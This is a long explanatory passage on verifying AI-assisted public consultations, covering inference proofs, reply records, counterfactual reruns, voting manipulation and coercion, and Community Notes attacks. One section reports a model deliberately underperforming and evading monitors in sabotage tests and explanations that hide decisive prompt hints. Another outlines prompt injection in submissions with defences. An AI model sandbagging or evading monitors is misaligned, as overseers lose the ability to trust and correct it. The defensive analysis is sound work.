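| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 33 seconds |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | about 0.02 seconds |

The comparison is unfair to DeepProve because the test used only 16 tokens at a time. In the smaller models, going from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs take about 1.8 times as long, so longer texts take less time per token. Part of Sable's advantage comes from newer hardware. Its proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so unlike zkLLM's, they do not hide the weights. But *Sable* reports that another recent system, FlashProve, offers zero knowledge with a similar proving time per parameter in use.

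If a letter and its prompt came to 500 tokens, Sable would need about 10 seconds for the proof. On one graphics card, a thousand letters would take just under three hours, and the 50,000 responses to the English and Welsh water consultation would take about six days. An agency could spend that long on an important rule.

Sable also fixes every rounding step, so the same input always gives exactly the same output. With an open-weight model, an outsider could then run the model again instead of needing a proof. Proofs are more useful when the company wants to protect its model or the outsider lacks the hardware.

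Other researchers are trying to make proofs smaller or faster to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the model into pieces and produces a proof of less than 4 kilobytes for each, but attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, takes longer to prove as the model grows. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the model's intermediate results into a Merkle tree, like the city's receipts, and reveals only those along one path through the model. Recording the results takes about 6 thousandths of a second, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same model. Checking one path gives weaker assurance because it could miss an error elsewhere, but it may be enough if the company cannot predict which path the checker will choose.

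Neither kind of check shows that the model interpreted the letter correctly. If the model classifies a sarcastic "What a lovely way to wake up" as praise for the lorries, a proof will confirm only that this model produced that answer. The proof also has to cover the prompt, because otherwise an instruction to ignore complaints about sleep would go unnoticed.

A receipt also can't show that a letter was labelled correctly. If the model assigned only "supplies for shops" to the resident's letter about her sleep and the bakery's flour, her receipt would still match, her letter would be on the list, and the count of themes would add up. Once she has seen and corrected the labels, the city should add their hash to the public list next to her letter. Outsiders can then trace the labels she approved into the count.

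## Showing how a submission affected the decision

A resident who has traced her approved labels into the count may still wonder whether they affected the rule. The city can reply to what she wrote and give reasons, or measure how much the result depended on what she and others submitted. The two are largely independent, since officials can reply carefully to an argument that doesn't change the rule.

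### Linking each submission to a clause

People can check a reply more easily if the city links each submission to the arguments it makes, each argument to a reply, and each reply to the clause of the rule it concerns. The city needs to record specific arguments for this, such as that reversing alarms wake people who would sleep through the engines, because it can't accept or reject a broad theme from the sorting step such as "effect on sleep".

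Many people may make the same argument, and one letter may contain several. The city therefore writes one reply per argument and links it to everyone who raised the point. With invented details, the entry for the nurse who measured the noise at her window might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submission | No. 412, a letter from a nurse |
| Argument | No. 17: option B is acceptable only if lorries switch off their reversing alarms at night |
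| Raised by | 64 submissions, including no. 412 |
| Evidence offered | 78 decibels at one window on 14 nights |
| What the city checked | Its own measurements at six addresses, which gave 71 to 80 decibels |
| Reply | Accepted in part. Silent reversing would endanger pedestrians, so drivers must use a quieter alarm that hisses instead of beeping. |
| Clause | 6(2), which was not in the draft |
| Date of reply | 4 May, nine days before the decision |
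| Responsible | Head of the noise department |

The nurse can follow the links from her letter to clause 6(2), and a haulier who dislikes the clause can follow them back to the measurements and the 64 submissions. The date of each reply matters because a reply written after the decision cannot have affected it. If the city adds a hash of each reply to the public list on the day an official writes the reply, nobody can backdate it.

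Rejected arguments need the most careful replies. Suppose a resident asks the city to allow only electric lorries at night. "We have carefully considered your suggestion" would fit any argument, so it doesn't show that the city considered hers. A better reply is that only 9 of the 140 lorries now delivering at night are electric, so the requirement would stop nearly all night deliveries until hauliers replaced the rest. The resident can then dispute the number, and she knows what would have to change for the city to agree.

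Standard codes would make the replies easier to analyse. US lenders who refuse a loan must give a specific reason, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes the standard list they choose from, with entries such as "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". With similar codes, outsiders could count how often the city rejected residents' arguments as too expensive and compare that with the figure for hauliers. But a code alone doesn't show what would cost too much, so each one needs a written reason next to it.

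The city also has to write for different readers. Nakao and Yokota argue in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) that statistical explanations suit IT experts, while most other people need ordinary language. The city could publish the whole record as a data file and send each participant a short letter about her own arguments.

### Records that organisations already keep

On the participation platform Decidim, officials can mark a proposal as accepted, rejected or under evaluation and add a reply. They can also link an accepted proposal to the resulting project and show the project's progress. This works well when officials accept or reject a whole proposal, but less well when they accept only one of four arguments in a letter.

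*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed record for teams that build AI models. A log starts with the team's data, model and measures of success. Each entry lists whom the team consulted and why, what it showed them, what they said and which changes the team considered. The team also records why it chose each change and how the change affected the measures. Barker and colleagues consider a written justification even more important when the team decides not to act.

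One sample log comes from a national health body that was developing a chatbot for asthma patients. A clinician listed the questions that usually come up in a consultation. The team tried retraining the model on this material and got unstable results, so it made answering the questions a requirement instead. The failed attempt stays in the log, where an auditor can see that the team considered it.

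Another log uses an invented compliance team but real measurements. An image recognition model got only 34% of a set of difficult vehicle pictures right, and the requirement was more than 50%. No single change raised the figure above 48%, but two changes together raised it to 55%. Without separate tests, nobody could have known whether both changes were necessary.

There is little evidence on how well such logs work. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, two of whom thought collecting the information from colleagues might be a nuisance. The logs are also mainly for insiders. The suggested default is wide viewing access within the organisation, which would not help a patient who wants to know what happened to her comment. The template has no step for the people consulted to confirm that the team reported their views correctly. A city would have to open the record to participants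 and let them dispute entries.

OpenAI has published something closer to a public reply. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. It then had a language model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and a language model used the largest disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally.

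OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, quotes the wording of one adopted change. OpenAI's Model Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and now allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three outcomes.

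The two negative answers are useful because in each one OpenAI names a popular preference and gives the reason that outweighed it. The adopted change is weaker evidence of influence, since it mostly clarifies something the document already allowed. OpenAI also says it concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, so an argument that only one participant made would probably get no reply.

Participants ranked answers to particular questions, so someone had to infer general rules from their choices. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that people would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. In the delivery example, the city could send the text of clause 6(2) to the 64 people behind argument 17 and ask whether it solves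 their problem.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published reasons behind such rankings. Participants rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full list has about 15 criteria per question, and a shorter one keeps at most four that are compatible with each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included both giving Islamic context and avoiding religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The short list contains neither. A city that condensed its list of arguments this way should keep an entry for each one it dropped, so that the person who made the argument can still find it.

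Written criteria also capture only part of what people want. Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new answers. In a little over 60% of comparisons, people preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Rerunning the calculation without a group

A counterfactual rerun measures the influence of submissions directly by repeating the calculation without some of them. A wins without the street's residents, and C wins without the delivery workers and shopkeepers, just as when those groups are not allowed to take part. Without the 800 other residents, B still wins with 1,400 points, against 1,000 for each of the other options.

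So each of the two small groups kept the option it liked least from winning. The system received, represented and counted the other 800 people's scores, but these did not affect which option won, mainly because those people rated the three options almost equally.

The city can also recalculate the result with scores changed rather than removed. If the street's residents had given B 3 points instead of 6, B would have had only 5,740 points and A would have won. The result therefore depended on their fairly good rating of B, the compromise, as well as their dislike of A.

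Removing any one person's submission would not change the decision here, so this test doesn't show what effect a submission had. B leads A by 240 points, and no one contributes more than six points to that lead. B leads C by 640 points, and no one contributes more than eight.

The city can still give the resident a more useful answer than "no effect". Her scores added six points to B's lead over A. A would have won if 41 people with her scores had not taken part, and C would have won if 81 delivery workers and shopkeepers had not taken part.

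Written arguments require a different kind of rerun, in which the city removes every letter that makes the same argument. Suppose a fire officer and a neighbour both warn that parked lorries would block fire engines. If either letter alone would lead the system to rule out option A, removing only one would not change the result. The city can find all the letters quickly only if it has kept the links in the reply record.

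If a language model produces the recommendation, it may vary between runs, so the city should run the system repeatedly both with and without the letters. If the system recommends B in 18 of 20 runs with the letters and 17 of 20 without them, the difference could easily be chance. If it recommends B in only 6 of 20 runs without them, that would be strong evidence that the argument affected the recommendation.

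A rerun repeats the software's calculation but not the official's reasoning. An official who had already decided on B might follow the recommendation only because it agreed with her. Rerunning the final count also doesn't show whether submissions affected which options were on the list. If noise complaints had led the city to add B, it would stay on the list even after the complainants' scores were removed. The record should therefore link each option to the submissions that led to it.

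### Shapley values

Removing one group at a time can hide an influence that two groups share. Suppose the 100 delivery workers and shopkeepers are split 60 to 40. B still wins if the city removes either group alone, so each group seems to have had no influence, but C wins if the city removes both.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes such combinations into account. The city starts with nobody's scores and adds the groups one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, it notes which group's arrival puts B in first place. With the original three groups, there are six orders:

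| Order of arrival | Winner after each step | Group that puts B first |
|---|---|---|
| Street, other residents, workers and shopkeepers | C, C, B | Workers and shopkeepers |
| Street, workers and shopkeepers, other residents | C, B, B | Workers and shopkeepers |
| Other residents, street, workers and shopkeepers | A, C, B | Workers and shopkeepers |
| Other residents, workers and shopkeepers, street | A, A, B | Street |
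| Workers and shopkeepers, street, other residents | A, B, B | Street |
| Workers and shopkeepers, other residents, street | A, A, B | Street |

A group's Shapley value is the share of orders in which its arrival moves B into first place. If a group's arrival could also move B out of first place, the city would subtract the share of orders in which that happens. The street's residents have a value of ½, the delivery workers and shopkeepers together have ½, and the other residents have 0. The values add up to 1, so they divide the responsibility for the result among the groups.

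If the drivers and shopkeepers count as separate groups, there are 24 possible orders for adding the groups. Adding the street's residents puts B first in 14 of them, adding the drivers does so in six, and adding the shopkeepers or the other residents does so in two each. The drivers and shopkeepers now have some influence, as they should. But the other residents' value has also risen, from 0 to 1/12, although nobody's scores have changed. This happens because C leads when only the street's residents and the shopkeepers are included, and adding the other residents then puts B first. The city should therefore publish the values under several groupings. Otherwise, it could choose a grouping that makes a group look more influential than it was.

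The work also grows quickly, because each extra group doubles the number of combinations. Three groups have eight combinations and 20 groups have about a million. For a thousand individuals, the number of combinations has 302 digits. The usual solution is to estimate the values from a random sample of orders. This is quick when the rule only adds up scores, but expensive if a language model has to sort all the letters again for every rerun. At the £240 that Consult cost for the water consultation, a thousand reruns would cost £240,000. The city could reuse the saved labels, but would then miss any effect the removed letters had on the list of themes.

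Individuals would learn little even from exact Shapley values, since the values for a thousand people would average 0.001. For most consultations, the city can just rerun the decision without each group, and without each pair of groups, and publish which option wins each time. Shapley values are worth the extra work when the effects of many groups overlap.

### Why a language model's reasons are weak evidence

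Asking a language model why it recommended B would take much less work, but the answer may be convincing and still be wrong about what the model did. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. Hofweber and colleagues reject a single large model partly because outsiders cannot tell which kind of explanation they are reading.

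Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that this text often leaves out what determined the answer. For example, reordering the choices in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, but the chain of thought then gives other grounds for the new answer. In other experiments, researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, and the models often wrote a made-up derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint.

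In the delivery example, the hint might be a statement in the prompt that the mayor prefers B. The model could then recommend B but give only noise and bread prices as its reasons. A resident who read only this explanation would not learn that the prompt had included the mayor's preference.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it made its prediction. Both the explanation and the answer can change from one run to the next, and even removing a comma from the input can change the answer.

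These explanations do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps other models to predict its behaviour. It did for every model tested, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations can therefore help to identify which factors to test, but they leave most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Larger models were not consistently better at explaining their behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes earlier findings that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model, so good results on exam questions might not apply to a rule about lorries.

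The newest models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results do not show that Astra would hide its reasons for recommending a delivery rule, but OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

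One such method, described in *Position* (2026), is to change the factor cited as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether its answer changes accordingly. If the explanation for choosing B is the nurse's measurement of 78 decibels, the city can change the figure to 48 and run the original and changed versions 20 times each. If the model recommends B just as often, the measurement was not decisive. If its recommendation changes, the measurement mattered, but the model may also have relied on something missing from its explanation.

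A published aggregation rule does not need this test, because anyone can repeat the calculation, and the calculation explains the decision. *Lie to Me* describes a way to give a language model some of the same advantage. The model translates a question into program code, and a computer runs the code to get the answer. The code therefore determines the answer, although the model may have translated the question wrongly.

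The city should therefore use the language model for work that people can inspect, such as labelling comments, and use a formula to choose between options. The regulator may still depart from the formula's recommendation and give reasons that, like a model's, were produced after the decision.

### Feeling heard without having influence

Asking participants whether they felt heard can mislead the city if it does this instead of running these tests. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) showed why. Students in the study received a performance target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenters set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all.

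Students who spoke before the decision considered the procedure fairest. Students who spoke afterwards could no longer change the target, but they still considered the procedure fairer than students who had no say did. People may value being listened to for its own sake, which is reasonable, but it means an organiser can make a process seem fairer without considering anyone's views.

The experiment involved a minor task and a single decision, so people who lose sleep every night may react differently. In experiments published in 1979, Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had a say and still got an unfair result could be more dissatisfied than people who had no say, if they learned that someone else also considered the result unfair. This could apply to neighbours on a street with lorries, who are likely to discuss the result with each other.

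Satisfaction therefore doesn't reliably show whether the city considered residents' arguments. A polite chatbot that repeats the resident's concerns and thanks her might get excellent ratings even if her letter never reaches an official. And a resident of one of the five streets may be furious about a decision even though it answered all her points.

The city could test whether its satisfaction survey measures more than courtesy. It could send a random half of the participants a specific reply and the other half a polite acknowledgement, then ask everyone how well the city had considered their views. After the survey, it would send specific replies to the second half too. If the two halves gave similar ratings, the survey would be measuring courtesy. It would be better to show each participant her argument next to the city's reply and ask whether the reply answers it. If she says no, an official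 can read the two texts and see what is missing.

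## Limiting manipulation and deciding what to publish

After the decision, the city can tell a resident that A would have won if 41 people with her scores had not taken part. This shows her how much the result depended on her street, but a haulage company could use the same figure to estimate how many such residents it would need to influence next time. Much of the information a city publishes to let people check results also helps anyone trying to manipulate them. An identity check offers only limited protection, because real participants can misreport their preferences, sell their answers or give them under pressure.

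### How people gain by misreporting

If 25 of the 800 other residents exaggerate by entering 10 for A and 0 for B, A beats B by 5,900 points to 5,895. By their honest scores, each of the 25 gains 0.2 points from this result, while each of the street's 100 residents loses 6.

The street's residents can exaggerate too. If two of them raise their score for B from 6 to 10, B leads again with 5,903. If everyone eventually gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, the totals will be 9,000 for A, 1,000 for C and 0 for B. These totals are ten times the number of first choices, so the scores will no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

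Misreporting can also backfire. Suppose the other participants answer honestly, and the street's residents try to get the ban by giving B 0 points. B falls to 5,440 and C stays at 5,400, so A, the option the residents wanted least, wins with 5,800. To misreport safely, people need a good idea of how everyone else will answer. The city should therefore keep the totals secret until nobody can change a submission.

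### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better rule for combining preferences cannot remove this problem completely. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such rules are very rare. Their theorem applies when:

- at least three options can win;
- participants may rank the options in any order;
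- the rule picks exactly one winner from the rankings, without using chance.

Under these conditions, a strategyproof rule must always choose one particular person's favourite, whatever everyone else wants. Every other rule sometimes gives somebody a reason to misreport their preferences.

For example, suppose 45 people put A first, 40 put C first and 15 put B first, and the option with the most first choices wins. If the 15 prefer C to A, they can make C win by putting it first instead of B. Using scores does not avoid this problem, because Gibbard also proved that when a procedure has three or more possible results, does not use chance and does not let one person decide everything, at least one participant can have preferences for which the best answer depends on what others enter.

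The theorem does not show how often people can gain from manipulation, or whether they will know enough to try. A city can also avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of the conditions. A majority vote between only two options is strategyproof. So is drawing one participant's ranking at random and adopting her first choice, but few councils would want to explain such a draw to the losers. In the delivery example, it would give the ban a 10% chance and the single street a 90% chance.

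### Using a median

The theorem also doesn't apply when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is, in either direction, from their favorite. Suppose five people choose a noise limit, and their preferred limits are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 decibels. The mean and the median are both 50. If the person who wants 60 enters 90 instead, the mean rises to 56, which is closer to the limit she wants, but the median stays at 50.

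She can move the median only by entering a number below 50. If she enters 40, the median falls to 45, which is further from what she wants. The same is true for everyone else, so no one can get a better result by entering a number other than the limit they prefer. This requires each person to have one preferred limit and to like other limits less the further they are from it in either direction.

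A median gives no extra weight to the people who would suffer most. The city could protect light sleepers by choosing the second-lowest of the five numbers, 45, instead of the middle one. Any position in the order is strategyproof for the same reason as the median, provided the city chooses the position in advance.

The protection fails if someone prefers both extremes to the middle. A hotel owner might most want a limit of 40 decibels, so that she can advertise quiet rooms. Her second choice might be 60, so that her laundry can arrive at night. A limit of 50 might give her neither benefit. If she honestly enters 40, the median is 50. If she enters 60 instead, the median becomes 55, which suits her better.

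It also fails for options A, B and C, which differ in both how much noise there is and who bears it. A median does not protect against fake identities either. Adding two invented participants who enter 90 to the five honest ones would raise the median from 50 to 55.

### When a receipt lets someone buy an answer

If the city publishes its aggregation rule, the haulage company will know that 10 and 0 are the most effective scores to enter. The city still has to announce the rule in advance, and well-connected lobbyists might find out a secret rule anyway.

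Receipts create a harder conflict, because a receipt that lets residents check their scores could also prove to a buyer how they scored. Suppose the company offers €50 to any of the 800 other residents who gives A 10 points and B 0. It needs only 25 of them, so it could buy the result for €1,250, but it will want proof that they gave those scores.

The receipt in the delivery example could provide that proof. If the resident gives the company her scores and the random number her phone added to them, the company can compute the hash and find it on the public list. An employer could demand the same information from his drivers. Krips and Willemson note in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems* that the original version of Helios has a similar weakness, because voters can hand over the random numbers used to encrypt their ballots.

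A system is receipt-free if participants cannot prove how they answered, even if they want to. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that this is hard to combine with verifiability because both concern what a voter can prove. In BeleniosRF, a version of Helios, the server adds its own random numbers to each encrypted ballot. The voter can still check a signature showing that nobody changed her vote, but she never has all the numbers she would need to prove how she voted.

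### Coercion resistance

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) showed that people can be coerced even when they have no receipt. An employer could order a driver not to take part, then check whether his name was among the participants. The employer could also make the driver enter random answers, which would usually waste the driver's vote, or demand the driver's secret key and vote in his place. A system is coercion-resistant if the employer cannot tell whether the driver obeyed any of these orders.

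Their method relies on fake credentials. In the delivery example it would work like this:

1. When a resident registers, she receives a secret code by a route that a coercer cannot observe, perhaps by post. The city publishes an encrypted copy of the code next to her name.
2. She submits her scores with another encrypted copy of the code, over a connection that does not reveal who she is.
3. If someone demands her code, she gives him an invented one. He can use it to submit scores, and they will appear on the public list like any others.
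4. After submissions close, the trustees shuffle the list and compare the encrypted codes with the official ones without revealing whose they are. They discard submissions with invented codes and count the rest.

The resident can use her real code whenever the coercer is not watching. Outsiders can still check the count, because the trustees must prove that they counted only submissions with genuine codes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that the proof must not identify which submissions had genuine codes.

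She loses some ability to check her own submission. If she mistypes her code, the system cannot warn her, because a coercer could use the same warning to detect a fake code. In a 2018 usability study of a similar system, described by Krips and Willemson, more than 90% of participants did not understand how fake votes worked. Participants also disliked not knowing whether the vote they had sent was real.

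A dishonest registration office could exploit this by keeping the real code and giving her only fakes. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) studies a registration kiosk designed to prevent this. The kiosk prints a proof with every code, real or fake, and all the proofs look valid to an outsider. The voter knows which code is real from what happened at the kiosk, but she cannot use the printout to convince anyone else. For this to work, she must visit a kiosk and notice if it departs from the correct steps.

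In the method of Juels and colleagues, the trustees' work also grows with the square of the number of participants. A thousand people would require about a million comparisons, which a computer can do, but a million people would require about a trillion. Juels and colleagues therefore considered the method practical only for small elections.

If the city publishes free text, the method fails, because a coercer can tell someone to include a particular string of random characters and then look for it on the list. Juels and colleagues excluded write-in votes for this reason. The city should therefore collect scores and written comments separately. It can protect the scores, but an employer who dictates a letter can always check whether it appears. This is another reason to judge letters by their arguments instead of their number.

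### Repeat votes and changed keys

A simpler method lets people submit again and counts only their latest submission. In Estonia, people who vote online can replace their vote by voting online again, and a paper vote cancels any online vote. Krips and Willemson report that online voting there closed two hours before polling stations did on the last day of advance voting, so that someone who had voted online under pressure still had time to vote on paper.

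Repeat voting is easy to understand, but a coercer can stay with the voter until the deadline or coerce them just before it. A voter who lives far from a polling station may have no way to override the coerced vote. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* expresses doubt that repeat voting reduces coercion at all.

Repeat voting also conflicts with a simple public list. If the list links a resident's new entry to her old one, the coercer will see that she changed her answer. If the city hides the link, outsiders can no longer see that her latest entry was counted, so the city has to publish a cryptographic proof that it was. BeleniosRF does not allow repeat voting, because voters would be unable to check which of their ballots the server had processed.

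Another method lets people change the key they use to sign their votes. The best-known example is MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2019. A participant can secretly replace her key and then sign a vote with the old one in front of a buyer. The vote appears on the list but does not count, and the buyer cannot tell. A coordinator decrypts the participants' messages, works out which votes are valid and publishes a proof that the total is correct.

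The coordinator therefore cannot falsify the total undetected, but can read everyone's answers and could tell a buyer which participants had cheated him. The method also fails if the buyer gets a participant's key and replaces it before she does. A participant can check that her messages are on the list and that the proof is valid, but she cannot prove to anyone else how she answered.

For a rule about lorries, repeat submissions are probably the best compromise. The city could add a private booth at the town hall on the last day, where a paper form would replace anything submitted online. If officials expected employers or landlords to put serious pressure on people, they would have a stronger case for fake credentials.

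### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes on X is an example of a system that publishes its code and data. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that this rule was open to coordinated abuse.

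The present system tries to find notes that people with opposing views both consider helpful. It estimates each rating as

rating = μ + user's leniency + note's helpfulness + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. A program finds the values that fit all the ratings best. Nobody tells it what the viewpoints are. It infers them from who agrees with whom, and in practice they usually correspond to political leaning. X normally shows a note only if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.4.

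Suppose 900 users have a viewpoint of +0.5 and 100 have −0.5. All 900 rate a note as helpful and all 100 rate it as unhelpful. If we draw a line through the two groups' average ratings, it runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at the neutral viewpoint. If μ is 0.2 and everyone is equally lenient, the note's helpfulness is 0.3, so X does not show it even though 90% of raters liked it. A second note that 80% of each group rates as helpful gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and appears. (The real calculation also pulls extreme estimates towards zero.)

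### What outsiders could check

X publishes the ratings after a 48-hour delay. X's *note ranking code* comes with instructions for reproducing the scores, and X says the results will match its own if the timing of the input data is right. Outsiders can therefore check the scores and test the design, but they cannot see why someone gave a rating or whether one person controls several accounts.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the public data to study a change in September 2022, when X, then called Twitter, began to judge contributors by how well their ratings matched each note's final status. New contributors needed a good record before they could write notes. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and those predicted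 from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people started to rate the way they expected the majority to. Other causes are possible, since Elon Musk bought the company that October and the user base was changing. But raters who had been active before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which supports their explanation. If a city raised participants' reputations for agreeing with its final decisions, they would have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

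### What studies found about coordinated rating

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coordinated group could make a note appear to have support from both sides. Among recent notes with at least 10 ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7% with the range of accounts that Selvam and colleagues had shown an attacker could create. The attack failed for every note that the system already classed as unhelpful.

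They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mainly for phone plans to keep ten accounts eligible. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, so even an honest rater may sometimes help a note she meant to oppose.

The study tested only the core formula, in simulations. As further safeguards, X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Four members of the research team work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

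X added a further defence before the study appeared. It asks selected contributors to rate a note and calculates a separate score from those ratings. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not show the note. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

A group of raters can also work together to hide notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings. When 5% to 20% of raters deliberately marked down one side's helpful notes, they could suppress nearly all of them and leave the other side's notes almost unaffected. The share needed depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. The system removes raters who often disagree with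 its results, but a large enough group can change the results and avoid removal.

The simulated raters followed simple rules, so the percentages may not apply to real people. On X, 5% of the 1.15 million raters in the data would be about 58,000 accounts, but in a consultation with a thousand participants it would be only 50 people. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulations, so a similar drop may be a warning sign. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that Meta's Oversight Board expects AI to make such attacks easier by helping people create and run many accounts.

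A note can fail to appear even without a coordinated attack. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Pratt had received 21,870 votes, but a news feed had updated the candidates' totals in two batches a minute apart. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that users wrote more than 50 notes correcting the claim and none of them appeared. The newsletter suggests that raters divided along party lines. A rule that requires agreement from both sides lets either side block a note, even one stating a fact that anyone can look up.

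The city still has a reason to publish its code, because public code and data allowed outsiders to find these weaknesses, and X responded to one of them. X publishes new ratings while people are still rating, but a consultation has an end date, so the city can withhold every total until manipulators can no longer use it.

The city could copy the defence that compares two scores. It would ask a random sample of affected people for their preferences and compare the result with the open consultation. A sample of 100 would probably reveal a campaign that had moved the average score for A by more than a point. It would not detect the 25 exaggerating residents, because they change the gap between A and B by only about a quarter of a point per participant.

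### Text meant to mislead a language model

A written submission can contain text meant to mislead the language model that sorts it. The most useful defence is to limit what the model can do. It should treat submissions only as material to label, choose labels from a fixed list and support each label with an exact quotation. An ordinary program can then reject any label not on the list and any quotation not in the submission.

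The model should read each letter separately when it assigns themes, so that a misleading letter cannot affect the labels on other letters. It should have no access to the scores, the participants' records or the final recommendation. The city can also have a second model flag suspicious letters for an official to read. Attackers may get past both models, so people still need to check a random sample of all letters.

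When officials find misleading text, they should keep the original and record what they did. They should also label the genuine arguments by hand, because the writer may have copied a template without knowing what it contained. If the misleading text might have affected a recommendation, the city can rerun the system without it.

Limiting the number of letters would make these checks easier. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop flooding is to "get every citizen to say one thing". But a strict limit would prevent a nurse from raising one point about alarms and another about parking. The city could instead accept one letter per person and let people revise their letters until the deadline.

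### Privacy in published comments

Removing a name from a letter may not hide who wrote it. If only one nurse on the street works nights, her neighbours will recognise a letter about a night nurse who has started making mistakes at work, and her employer might too. Software can remove addresses and telephone numbers, but it will often miss details that only people who know the writer would recognise.

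The city should show each participant the exact text it plans to publish and let her remove details or ask for a summary instead. An auditor can compare the summary with the original. The city should publish the names of companies and associations, because they need less protection than individuals and readers should be able to see when a letter comes from a company that would profit from the rule. Private individuals should be able to choose whether they are named.

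Published statistics can also reveal a person's preferences. Suppose a shopkeeper who lives on the affected street gives A 2 points, B 9 and C 1. The city publishes totals of 2, 609 and 1,001 for all the street's residents, and totals of 0, 600 and 1,000 for residents who do not own a shop. If she is the only shopkeeper living there, anyone can subtract the second set from the first and learn her scores. Publishing results under several groupings helps people see a group's influence, but it also makes such cases more likely.

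The city could require every published group to have at least 20 members, and any two published groups to differ by at least 20 people. It should also check whether someone could combine several totals to isolate a smaller group. Alternatively, it could add a small random number to each group's total. This hides individuals better but makes the totals inexact, so the city should do it only for group statistics and publish exact overall totals.

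A participant may later want the city to delete her letter, but the public list of receipts is append-only. The city can allow for this by listing only a hash, computed from the letter and a long random number that it keeps off the list. If it deletes both the letter and the random number, the hash stays on the list but no longer reveals anything useful. Copies of the letter that other people have already downloaded will remain, so she should see the text before publication as well as have a right to delete it afterwards.

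### What to publish and when

Delaying publication resolves some of these conflicts. For example, seeing the language model's prompt could help people write letters that manipulate the model. If the city publishes only the prompt's hash before the consultation and the prompt itself afterwards, outsiders can check that officials did not change it in between.

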